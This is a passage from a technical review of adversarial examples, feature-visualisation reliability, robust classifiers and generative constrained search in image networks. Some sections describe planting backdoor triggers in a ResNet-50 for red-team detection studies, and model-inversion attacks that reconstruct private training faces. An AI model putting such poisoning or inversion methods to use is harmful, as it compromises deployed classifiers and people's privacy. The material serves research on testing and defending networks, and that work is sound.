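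The difference in methods may explain the disagreement better. Gradient ascent has to move an image much farther to reach high confidence in a robust network. If those movements mostly follow a few shared directions, they add a lot of variance in those directions and lower the participation ratio. For example, uniform noise the size of a CIFAR-10 image has a total variance of 256, spread equally over 3,072 directions. Adding movements with a total variance of 600 over ten directions cuts the participation ratio from 3,072 to about 20, even though the original noise remains. The 2026 trend may therefore partly reflect how far the images moved. Applying both methods to the same networks would help settle this.

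### Near every image without filling the space

Distance is the measure that matters most for adversarial examples, and it can be short even when the volume is tiny. Ford and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier, for which the mislabelled images form a half-space. Suppose someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value of a correctly labelled image, and the classifier then gets a fraction μ wrong. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is

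distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard normal curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away. With 3,072 pixel values, the noisy images themselves are typically 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

The formula also worked fairly well for neural networks. In one ImageNet example, noise with σ = 0.08 changed the label of a panda photograph to "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the nearest errors were mostly about as far away as the formula predicts.

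Half-spaces also show that a region can be near every image in the space while containing almost none of them. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the possible CIFAR-10 images fill a 3,072-dimensional cube. The images whose average pixel value is above 0.552 form a half-space whose boundary is 2.9 units from the centre of the cube.

The average pixel value of a random image is close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0052. Only about one random image in 10²³ has an average above 0.552, which is ten standard deviations from 0.5. Yet raising every pixel value by about 0.05, a barely visible change in brightness, moves a typical random image into this region. The image moves a distance of about 2.9, whereas two random images are typically 22.6 apart.

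A network could have a region like this for each of 1,000 classes, each in its own direction. Nearly every random image would then be close to all 1,000 regions, although together the regions would hold only about one random image in 10²⁰. An attacker could easily reach any class from almost any starting point, but testing the network on random images would never reveal the regions.

Other shapes separate the measures in other ways. The table compares three shapes in the same 3,072-dimensional space.

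| Shape | Share of random images | Ordinary dimension | Distance from a typical random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space 2.9 from the centre | About 1 in 10²³ | 3,072 | About 2.9 |
| Flat subspace in a random direction | 0 | 3,060 | About 1.4 |
| Ball of radius 5 around one random image | Less than 1 in 10¹³⁰⁰ | 3,072 | About 17.6 |

The flat subspace has no volume, but it is the closest of the three to a random image, with an average squared distance of (3,072 − 3,060)/6, or 2. The ball has full dimension but is almost as far from a random image as another random image is. So a high-dimensional region doesn't necessarily have a large volume or lie close to a random image.

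A region with a large enough volume must be close to typical noisy images. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues use. Among all regions with a given probability under normally distributed noise, a half-space has the largest median distance from the noisy images.

The same reasoning works for uniformly random images, because a function that turns normally distributed numbers into uniform ones shrinks every distance to at most 0.4 times its original length. Any region that contains one in every 10²³ random images is therefore within about 4 units of at least half of all random images, whatever its shape.

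This guarantee is too weak to be useful for much smaller regions. If a region held only one in e²⁰⁰⁰ of the 28-by-28 images, the inequality would show only that half of them are within about 25 units of it, which is more than twice the typical distance between two random images of that size (11.4). The counts for the network that separated 0s from 1s therefore don't show whether its region for 1 is close to most images.

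The distances in the 2026 study are better evidence on this question than its dimension estimates. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the squared distance from random noise to a high-confidence image of a chosen class was close to zero on average. The search doesn't look for the nearest such image, so the nearest one can only be closer. The starting noise can explain the dimension estimates but not these distances, because they measure how far the search moved from that noise.

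For the most robust networks, the search moved an average squared distance of about 600, or a distance of 24.5. That is farther than the 22.6 between two random images. The search may have missed closer images.

For ordinary networks, high-confidence regions are rarely far away, even if some classes are extremely rare among random images, as airplanes were in the early CIFAR-10 experiments.

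## Whether feature visualisations show how a network treats real images

A tiny change to random noise can make an ordinary network highly confident, so an unconstrained search for a high-scoring image usually ends in something that still looks like noise. Feature visualisation uses this kind of search, called activation maximisation, to show people what a unit or class responds to. To avoid images that look like noise, researchers constrain the search, and the results often contain recognisable fur, wheels or feathers. But Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network processes such images quite differently from photographs of the same class.

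### How constraints shape the images

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) argues that generating images by optimisation avoids the ambiguity of photographs such as the bird on a branch, because it separates what causes a unit's activity from what merely accompanies that activity.

The fine, meaningless patterns in images optimised without constraints may come partly from layers that shrink the image by skipping or pooling positions, because these layers leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

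One remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or to blur the image at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep a high score. A third is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic results but makes it unclear which details come from the classifier and which from the generative model.

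Olah and colleagues mostly use random changes to the image. At each of 2,560 steps, their program shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The program also adjusts the strengths of waves of different frequencies (the image's Fourier transform) instead of individual pixels, which reduces fine noise. They couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also changes which images it finds.

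A single image can mislead even when it is clear. One unit's image showed eyes and the curved top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues generated several different images for that unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to the fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Comparing visualisations with photographs

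If a visualisation of "cat" shows the features a network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea with what they call a sanity check. They used the method of Olah and colleagues to visualise units in the last layer of Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. Each of those units stands for one known class, so it is clear what should activate it.

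They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. For comparison, they used ImageNet photographs that the network had labelled correctly. They then recorded the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers.

To compare two images at a given layer, they ranked all the layer's activations from lowest to highest for each image and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation). It is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Two photographs of cats don't correlate perfectly, and a cat and an airplane may correlate somewhat, so the result needs two baselines:

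score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and s_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If s_vis were 0.21, s_same 0.30 and s_diff 0.20 at some layer, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means that visualisations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another.

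The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were as similar to photographs of pizza as to visualisations of cats. The score rose over the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Some rise in similarity in the last layers is unsurprising, because the search directly raises the score of a last-layer unit. Geirhos and colleagues add that the network could still have reached similar late-layer activations by different routes. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges, but they expect it to match them in the middle and later layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units for object parts and complex concepts.

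Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the low scores might be due only to visualisations being unfamiliar, since they look unlike photographs. They recalculated the baselines with two other collections: ImageNet-V2, which has newer photographs of the same classes and on which standard networks do about 10–15% worse, and NINCO, which has only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In both, photographs of the same class were much more similar to each other than visualisations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs therefore can't explain the low scores, but unfamiliarity still might, because visualisations may be much farther from the training data than either collection is.

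The check is less conclusive about which features the network uses. The correlation weights every value in a layer equally, and the largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. A visualisation could activate the few units that matter most for recognising cats and still score near 0 because it affects the others in an unusual way. The test also covers only the last-layer units of one network, whereas most of the images Olah and colleagues published show channels in the middle of the network.

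A visualisation that passes the check could still mislead. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, a unit might respond only to grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would then pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and running the check on every new method.

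### What a unit's highest and lowest points can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose visualisations are unrelated to how the networks behave on real images, so a visualisation alone doesn't guarantee anything about that behaviour. They then proved how much someone would need to know about a unit beforehand for its visualisation to be reliable.

Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that visualisation works perfectly and finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both values. If we then guess that f(x) for a new image is halfway between those values, we are never wrong by more than half the difference between them. According to the theory, for most kinds of function, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

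A one-pixel image shows why. Suppose the activation f(x) has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. One function that fits stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. Another starts rising at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, so the visualisation doesn't show whether f(0.5) is closer to the minimum or the maximum, and any prediction of it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

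A ReLU network can compute either function exactly, and each function is the best fit to some set of training data. Knowing that the unit belongs to a trained neural network therefore doesn't rule out either one. A general black box could be any function, including these two, so no guarantee is possible for it either.

| What someone knows about the unit | Guaranteed accurate prediction of f(x) | Guarantee of whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum |
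|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine, monotonic or convex | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is affine, with more than one input | No | No |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

Even an affine function of two pixels can't always be fully worked out from a lowest and a highest point, though some can. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

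The slope limit is the most relevant condition for real networks. A guarantee is possible only if the limit is less than twice the average slope between the function's lowest and highest points, so the function can bend only a little. Geirhos and colleagues note that a lower slope limit is associated with greater robustness to adversarial examples, so robust classifiers come closer to meeting this condition.

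These are worst-case results. For every function that someone predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualisation that they would get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces the second kind, but the functions in their proofs are very simple, so a network might learn them.

They tested one prediction of the theory, that visualisations should be more useful for units that behave more linearly. For 84 units, they ran gradient ascent from photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps. The less it turned at the start, the better people had done in earlier experiments at predicting the unit's response (a rank correlation of −0.36). This is weak support at best, since the correlation weakened when they included later steps and another measure of linearity showed no relationship.

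### Whether people can predict a unit's response

People can often use visualisations to predict what will activate a unit, though this isn't guaranteed. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images optimised to activate a channel as much or as little as possible, then asked them which of two photographs activated it strongly. Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 ± 5%.

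But participants were more accurate, faster and more confident when the reference images were photographs that strongly activated the channel. The task was also fairly easy, because one photograph in each pair produced an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. The 82% result is consistent with the theorems, since people can still be right about particular units, but it suggests that visualisations are often a better guide to real units than they would be in the worst case.

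A harder test is whether visualisations help people understand what causes a unit to activate, which was the main argument for making them. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this by showing people two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asking which copy would activate a unit more. Over more than 12,000 trials with 323 online participants and two experts, it found no evidence that visualisations gave people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives did.

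Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the sanity check may explain why photographs are more helpful than visualisations. If a network processes the two differently through most of its layers, visualisations are a poor guide to how it responds to photographs. This is plausible, but the check used last-layer units and the experiments with people used units from across the network, so nobody has yet shown that units with lower scores on the check are harder for people to predict.

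### Finding planted faults

Photographs can't reveal a fault if none of them contains its trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether synthetic images could reveal such faults. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into photographs, four were visual styles, and four were ordinary objects. For example, the network labelled almost any photograph with a pasted-in smiley face as a bullfrog, and 31% of photographs containing a fork as a cicada.

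The researchers then generated images for each wrongly assigned label and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. Each method had its own group of 100 participants. The table gives the average share of participants who chose correctly.

| Source of the images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 12.5% |
| Fourier visualisation of inner units | 12% |
| Fourier visualisation of the class unit | 12% |
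| CPPN visualisation of inner units | 24% |
| CPPN visualisation of the class unit | 37% |
| Adversarial patches, optimised to work on many photographs | 30% |
| Patches made by adjusting an image generator | 47% |
| All nine tools together | 49% |

The Fourier visualisation approach of Olah and colleagues was no better than guessing. The best visualisations came from CPPNs, the kind of small image-generating network that also produced the patterned fooling images in 2015. The way the search represents an image can therefore matter as much as the objective it maximises.

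The CPPN results also varied widely around their average. For the class unit, 97% of participants identified the smiley face and 83% the fork, but only 1% identified a strawberry and 4% a doughnut. For three of the four visual styles, 1% or less identified the style. Scores that far below chance mean that the images led people to a wrong answer. Someone looking for an unknown fault would have no way to tell whether an image was informative or misleading.

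Casper and colleagues caution that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because planting tends to link the trigger strongly to the label. Even so, visualisation sometimes revealed a real cause of the network's behaviour that tests on ordinary photographs would have missed. The sanity check would be a poor way to judge this use. A bullfrog visualisation that contains a smiley face is informative because it differs from photographs of bullfrogs.

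### Newer methods and vision transformers

Much of the work since then has tried to make the images clearer, especially for vision transformers. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) applied Fourier visualisation to three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug", but the transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images by eye and did not run the sanity check.

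*Probing the Probes* (2025) used the method of Olah and colleagues to visualise directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "boat" or "horse". The images were sometimes hard to interpret, but they contained exaggerated features of the right concept and were consistent with the photographs that activated each direction most.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combined visualisation with edits to the network. An autoencoder picked out features from the last layers of a ResNet-18 that sorted photographs into ten classes. A visualisation of one feature showed the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik then changed the network's final weights to suppress chosen features. Suppressing the main "church" feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on other classes. This is close to the use Geirhos and colleagues recommend, since the visualisation suggests what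 a feature represents and its effect is tested on real photographs. However, the edit can't confirm that the visualisation depicts the feature accurately.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) produced the largest gains in clarity. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the synthetic image and those of 50 real photographs, then minimises the difference between the two sorted lists rather than maximising activations. If a channel's activations at four positions were 5, 4, 1 and 0 in the synthetic image and 5, 1, 0 and 0 in a typical photograph, the search would reduce the second activation from 4 towards 1 and the third from 1 towards 0. This discourages the repeated eyes and petals that fill many other visualisations.

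The next table compares VITAL with Fourier visualisation and MACO. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency at its level in a typical photograph and adjusts only how the waves line up. The columns show how often the visualised network, and then CLIP, gave an image the intended label.

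| Images | ResNet-50's own label | CLIP's label | ViT-L/16's own label | CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 1.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 44.3% | 3.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 99.8% | 68.2% |

CLIP correctly labelled 69.1% and 64.8% of the real comparison photographs, so it recognised VITAL's images about as easily as the photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the images also came much closer to the right class with VITAL than with other methods.

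The older methods may not have been at their best in this comparison. For 90 inner units of ResNet-50, a Fourier image activated the unit more strongly than one of its 50 most activating photographs only 31% of the time, whereas Geirhos and colleagues found that visualisations usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does.

Görgün and colleagues, Zhu and Cangelosi, and Flovik do not cite *Don't trust your eyes*, and none uses the sanity check in their main experiments. VITAL would probably score higher on it than Fourier visualisation, because it makes activations inside the network resemble those from photographs of the same class. But part of that higher score would result from the matching itself, since an image made to match photographs of cows would tend to include grass whether or not the class unit uses the grass.

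VITAL can optionally correct for this by giving more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. With the correction, the visualisation of an agaric mushroom showed mainly the cap and spore colour, while without it the image looked more like a whole mushroom. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between making images easy for people to understand and keeping them faithful to what the network uses.

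## Classifiers and constraints that yield recognisable images

VITAL produces clear images by matching the activations of real photographs. Other methods produce recognisable images by training the classifier differently, changing how the search stores the image, or searching only among images that a generative model can produce. Most of these methods still follow the gradient of a class score, as did the searches that ended in static.

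### A classifier trained on its own worst cases

Plain activation maximisation can produce recognisable animals and objects if the classifier is robust, as Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). Instead of the ordinary average loss L(x, y), adversarial training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y), over all changes δ of length at most ε

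For each training image, training takes seven gradient steps to search for the change, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed image. The limit ε was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. Spread evenly over an image, a change of either size alters each pixel value by less than 1% of its range.

To make an ImageNet picture of a given class, Santurkar and colleagues used these steps:

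1. Shrink the class's training images to a quarter of their width and height, and calculate their mean and covariance.
2. Draw a random image from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and enlarge it to full size. It has colours typical of the class but no clear object.
3. Take 60 gradient steps of length 1 that lower the loss for the class.
4. After each step, if the image is more than 40 from its starting point, pull it back to that distance.

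They scored the results with the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The Inception Score is based on a standard classifier's predictions for the images. It ranges from 1 to the number of classes, and is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary. FID measures how much the mean and covariance of a network's internal features differ between generated and real images, so lower is better. BigGAN and WGAN-GP, in the table below, are generative models trained to make images.

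| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN on ImageNet but a far worse FID, at 36.0 compared with 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The search optimised a classifier's confidence, and the Inception Score increases with such confidence. FID is therefore the fairer comparison, and it shows that the images are still quite unlike photographs.

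The starting images already contain information about the class, which also helps, but this can't be the whole explanation. In another test, the search began from photographs of other classes and could move a distance of up to 300, whereas two random images of the same size are typically about 158 apart. The results still resembled the target class. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure makes only imperceptible and meaningless changes, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022).

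Robust training lowers a classifier's accuracy. The ImageNet classifier used to make these images was right 45% of the time, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained with a smaller ε, to keep accuracy high while still generating images.

A robust classifier can also learn the wrong feature. Santurkar and colleagues trained one to tell horses from zebras, limiting how much each pixel could change instead of the total length of the change. The classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, so raising the horse score did not turn zebras into horses.

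### Why robustness changes the gradient

A classifier with two inputs, s and n, illustrates what adversarial training does. Suppose its logit is as + bn, where s is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Because n is 0 in all the training data, ordinary training leaves b at its random starting value. The gradient of the logit with respect to the inputs is (a, b), so if both weights are 2, activation maximisation changes n as fast as it changes s.

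A worst-case change of length ε lowers the correct class's logit by ε√(a² + b²). With ε = 0.5 and both weights at 2, the logit falls from 2 to 0.59. If b were 0, it would fall only to 1. Adversarial training treats all directions alike, but only the weight a helps separate the classes. Training therefore pushes b towards 0, and the gradient ends up pointing along s alone.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make this argument for images. At a point on the data manifold, they split the gradient g into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, g_off. They prove that

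(mean squared response to off-manifold noise) / (mean squared response to all noise) = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

when the noise is very small. Noise with variance σ² in every direction changes the output by about g·u, where u is the noise, and the mean square of this is σ²‖g‖². The off-manifold part of the noise contributes σ²‖g_off‖², and dividing one by the other gives the result. A network that barely responds to off-manifold noise therefore must have a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold.

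They also prove that an ideal classifier's gradient excludes whatever is unrelated to the label. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, for example, the gradient is zero in the background. To test the theory, they compared classifiers' gradients with those of a generative model, which point towards more probable images. The gradients were more similar in networks that were more robust off the manifold, whether through adversarial training or other methods.

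Too much robustness is harmful. In the two-input example, if ε is greater than 1, the worst-case change can reverse s itself, and the best the classifier can do is set a to 0 as well. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime excessive robustness.

The theorem is about tiny steps from a point on the manifold, whereas activation maximisation makes long moves, often from images off it. A robust classifier may also accept images far from the manifold. If b is 0, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) get the same logit, although n is never 5 in the data. The search then leaves n unchanged, so any noise in the starting image stays there. This may be why the 2026 study of high-confidence regions, which started its searches from uniform noise, got only a few recognisable images from its most robust networks.

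### Adding up images of many sizes

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, get recognisable images from CLIP without retraining it. CLIP turns an image or a caption into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and a caption fits an image when their embeddings point in similar directions. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the search adjusts a stack of images P_r, whose sizes range from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. The picture is

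I = ½ + ½ tanh(sum of all the P_r, each enlarged to full size)

The tanh function keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The search then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Build the picture from the stack, and make 32 copies.
2. Shift each copy at random by up to 56 pixels in each direction, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2.
3. Measure how closely the copies' embeddings match the caption's, using three versions of CLIP.
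4. Change every image in the stack at once, following the gradient of the combined score.

Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why this avoids noise-like images, but the chain rule explains part of it. For example, a four-pixel picture can be made by adding one coarse number to all four pixels and a separate fine number to each. If the gradient is 1 at every pixel, the coarse number's gradient is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the coarse number rises by 0.4 and each fine number by 0.1, so every pixel rises by 0.5. If the gradient is 1 at two pixels and −1 at the other two, the coarse number's gradient is 0, and each pixel moves by only 0.1.

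Smooth changes therefore grow five times as fast as fine patterns in this example. In a full stack, with one image at every size from 1 to 224, a uniform change in brightness grows about 82,000 times as fast as a one-pixel checkerboard with the same gradient at each pixel. This figure ignores the effect of tanh.

As in feature visualisation, the random shifts also suppress fine patterns. Moving a one-pixel checkerboard sideways by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so averaging over shifted copies tends to cancel its gradient. When Fort and Whitaker adjusted pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Adding shifts, noise and extra models produced some structure, but only the full method produced a coherent image.

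The stack doesn't rule out noise-like images, because the 224 × 224 layer alone can represent almost any image. It only changes which high-scoring image the search reaches first. CLIP still gives high scores to the noise-like images that the direct search found.

Fort and Whitaker support the method's quality mostly with example pictures, and do not test whether people or other networks recognise them. They also report that the strength of the pictures' frequencies falls off as 1/f², as in natural images. This is weak evidence of realism, since random noise can have the same spectrum and the stack itself favours low frequencies. Quality varied between runs, and some versions of CLIP worked badly for no obvious reason.

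CLIP tends to give a high score to a picture with the caption's content spelled out in it, so they also had to steer the search away from text by adding the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" as a second target with a negative weight. The published pictures therefore leave out a kind of image that CLIP tends to score highly.

### Searching only among plausible images

A stronger constraint is to choose a distribution of realistic images in advance and search only within it. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, use this to find typical images that get a chosen confidence c. Images with exactly that confidence are too rare for a random search to hit, so the method gives each image x the weight

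p(x) · exp(−(f(x) − c)² / 2σ²)

where p(x) is the image's probability under the chosen distribution, f(x) is the classifier's confidence and σ is 0.05. If c is 100%, an image with 95% confidence keeps 61% of its weight, and one with 80% keeps only 0.03%. A random walk then visits images in proportion to their weights. For digits, the walk moves through the input numbers of a generative model, so every image it visits is one that the model can draw.

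In one test on computer-rendered scenes of cubes, cylinders and spheres, the method found a scene of cubes and cylinders that the classifier was 97.1% confident contained a sphere. Removing one small red cylinder reduced that confidence to 0.1%. Such cases are hard to find in a test set. Booth and colleagues found 84 confident errors among MNIST's 10,000 test digits, but 60 of these were mislabelled digits.

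They found images that the classifier split about evenly between two digits for 38 of the 45 pairs when the generative model drew slightly blurry digits, but they rarely succeeded when it drew sharper ones. To check whether the search was at fault, they trained a classifier to give similar probabilities to each digit and the next, and the search then succeeded for all ten pairs. They concluded that an ordinary classifier is rarely uncertain about sharp digits. That is plausible, but the test only shows that the search can find large regions of uncertainty, and the search might still miss thin ones.

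The random walk works only when the generative model has few inputs. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein) instead uses gradients to search Stable Diffusion, a large model that makes pictures from captions by removing noise step by step. It uses a non-random version of these steps, so the starting noise and the encoded caption determine the picture. The classifier's gradient can therefore pass back through every step to adjust both.

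One experiment generated pictures that CLIP confidently assigned to a class and an ordinary ImageNet classifier did not. The pictures for "waffle iron" showed waffles, and those for "wooden spoon" showed spoons lying on wooden tables. A search for real photographs of the same things confirmed the fault these pictures suggested. CLIP classified two photographs of waffles as waffle irons with near certainty. It also labelled photographs of stone bridges "steel arch bridge", a mistake it makes on 14% of ImageNet's viaducts.

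Another experiment searched for pictures that a robust classifier accepted and an ordinary one did not. It found cartoon-like animals with smooth surfaces and little texture. In the examples shown, the robust classifier's confidence was 66% to 92%, and the ordinary one's was at most 6%. The pictures are easy to recognise but don't look like photographs, so an image can be recognisable without lying near the training data.

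### How far the gradient points along the manifold

A generative model can produce realistic images even when the classifier's gradient is mostly noise. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured this for model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the private photographs used to train a face classifier. The attacker trains a generator G on other people's faces, then searches for inputs z for which the classifier identifies the generated image as the target person with high confidence.

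By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the generator's input z is Jᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the image's pixels and each column of the matrix J shows how the image changes when one entry of z changes. Any part of g perpendicular to all the columns of J contributes nothing to Jᵀg, so the gradient for z excludes pixel changes that the generator can't produce through a small change in z.

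To measure how much it discards, Peng and colleagues computed an alignment score, ‖Pg‖/‖g‖, where Pg is the part of the gradient g that lies along the generator's manifold. A score of 1 means the whole gradient lies along the manifold. Even a random direction scores about √(k/d), for a generator with k inputs and images with d values. This is 0.090 for a generator with 100 inputs and 64 × 64 colour images, and 0.058 for one with 512 inputs and 224 × 224 colour images.

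Ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher than random directions, and their scores stayed low while the search raised their confidence. A score of 0.09 means that more than 99% of the gradient's squared length lies outside the generator's manifold. The images look like faces mainly because the generator can produce little else.

The score measures alignment with one generator rather than with the true data manifold, so some of the discarded gradient may correspond to real features of the target person that the generator never learned to produce.

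Peng and colleagues then trained networks to have better-aligned gradients and attacked those networks. In this experiment they estimated the manifold with a different model, under which random directions score about 0.14. Attack accuracy is how often a second classifier, trained on the same people, labels the reconstructions as the target person.

| Network | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
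|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Peng and colleagues say the rise from the ordinary network to network B supports their hypothesis that better-aligned gradients make a network easier to invert. They attribute network C's drop to its lower accuracy. But the rise is under three percentage points, and they attacked each network only once.

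Averaging the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image gave a larger gain. In one high-resolution attack, it raised attack accuracy from 81.5% to 93.8%. Direct Ascent Synthesis uses shifted copies in a similar way.

### Realistic faces of the wrong person

These attack accuracies may be too high, because a reconstruction can show a realistic face that isn't the target's. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) collected reconstructions that did not show the target person and ran them through the kind of second classifier researchers use to score attacks. For comparison, they paired photographs of unrelated people with random names from the classifier's list.

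| Second classifier | Wrong reconstructions it accepted | Unrelated photographs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| MaxViT | 74.0% | 0.2% |
| FaceNet | 97.6% | 0.0% |

Ho and colleagues conclude that many of the reconstructions contain adversarial patterns that carry over from one classifier to another. This is probably part of the explanation, but their comparison with random photographs exaggerates it. A reconstruction might share the target's hair, age or skin tone and still not look like the same person, whereas a random photograph usually shares none of these. Photographs of people who closely resemble the target would be a better comparison.

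Two classifiers can both identify someone with near certainty in a realistic image of a different person. Searching within a generator's outputs therefore doesn't prevent false positives and can make them harder to notice. Ho and colleagues recommend judging reconstructions with general-purpose models that can compare images, because these don't share the target classifier's task.

### What the constraints leave out

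A constrained search may also miss the inputs that a network responds to most strongly. Augustin and colleagues examined a unit that seemed to respond to the sand behind fiddler crabs. Starting from two photographs of crabs, their method, DiG-IN, added more sand and raised the unit's activation to 5.7 and 3.1. An earlier method that changed pixels freely reached 9.8 and 10.1, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns. The comparison is not quite even, because DiG-IN also had to preserve the crab. Still, someone who saw only the realistic images would conclude that the unit detects sand, without knowing that other patterns activate it much more.

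The generative model can also supply the content by itself. DiG-IN's comparisons of classifiers start from a caption such as "a photograph of a koala", so the first picture shows a koala before the search uses either classifier. Only the later changes reveal anything about the classifiers. The method can't find a fault if Stable Diffusion can't draw an image that triggers it. Booth and colleagues similarly warn that finding no failures doesn't mean a classifier has none.

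Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) show in *Inverting Neural Networks* how different the results can be without such a constraint. An earlier method by two of them started from training digits or their averages and produced images that looked much like the training data. Their new methods start from random images or deliberately add random noise, and they produced images that look like static. The networks assigned each of these images to its target digit with at least 90% confidence. The networks included two transformers, one 99.8% accurate on MNIST.

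One of the new methods works backwards through a fully connected network. At each layer, it calculates an input that would give the required output, then adds a random vector from the layer's null space, the set of input changes that don't affect its output. A single layer that turns 784 pixels into ten scores has a null space of at least 774 dimensions. Adding noise in those directions to a real digit therefore doesn't change the network's confidence.

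Pattichis and colleagues report that the images looked more random for larger networks, but they judged this by eye, from one displayed image per digit and network. Neither new method has a step that keeps pixel values in the valid range, so some of the inputs may not be valid images, unlike the static that fooled LeNet and AlexNet. However, the results cover more recent transformers, and they show that images can resemble the training data because of where the search started.

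## New networks trained on images drawn from a classifier

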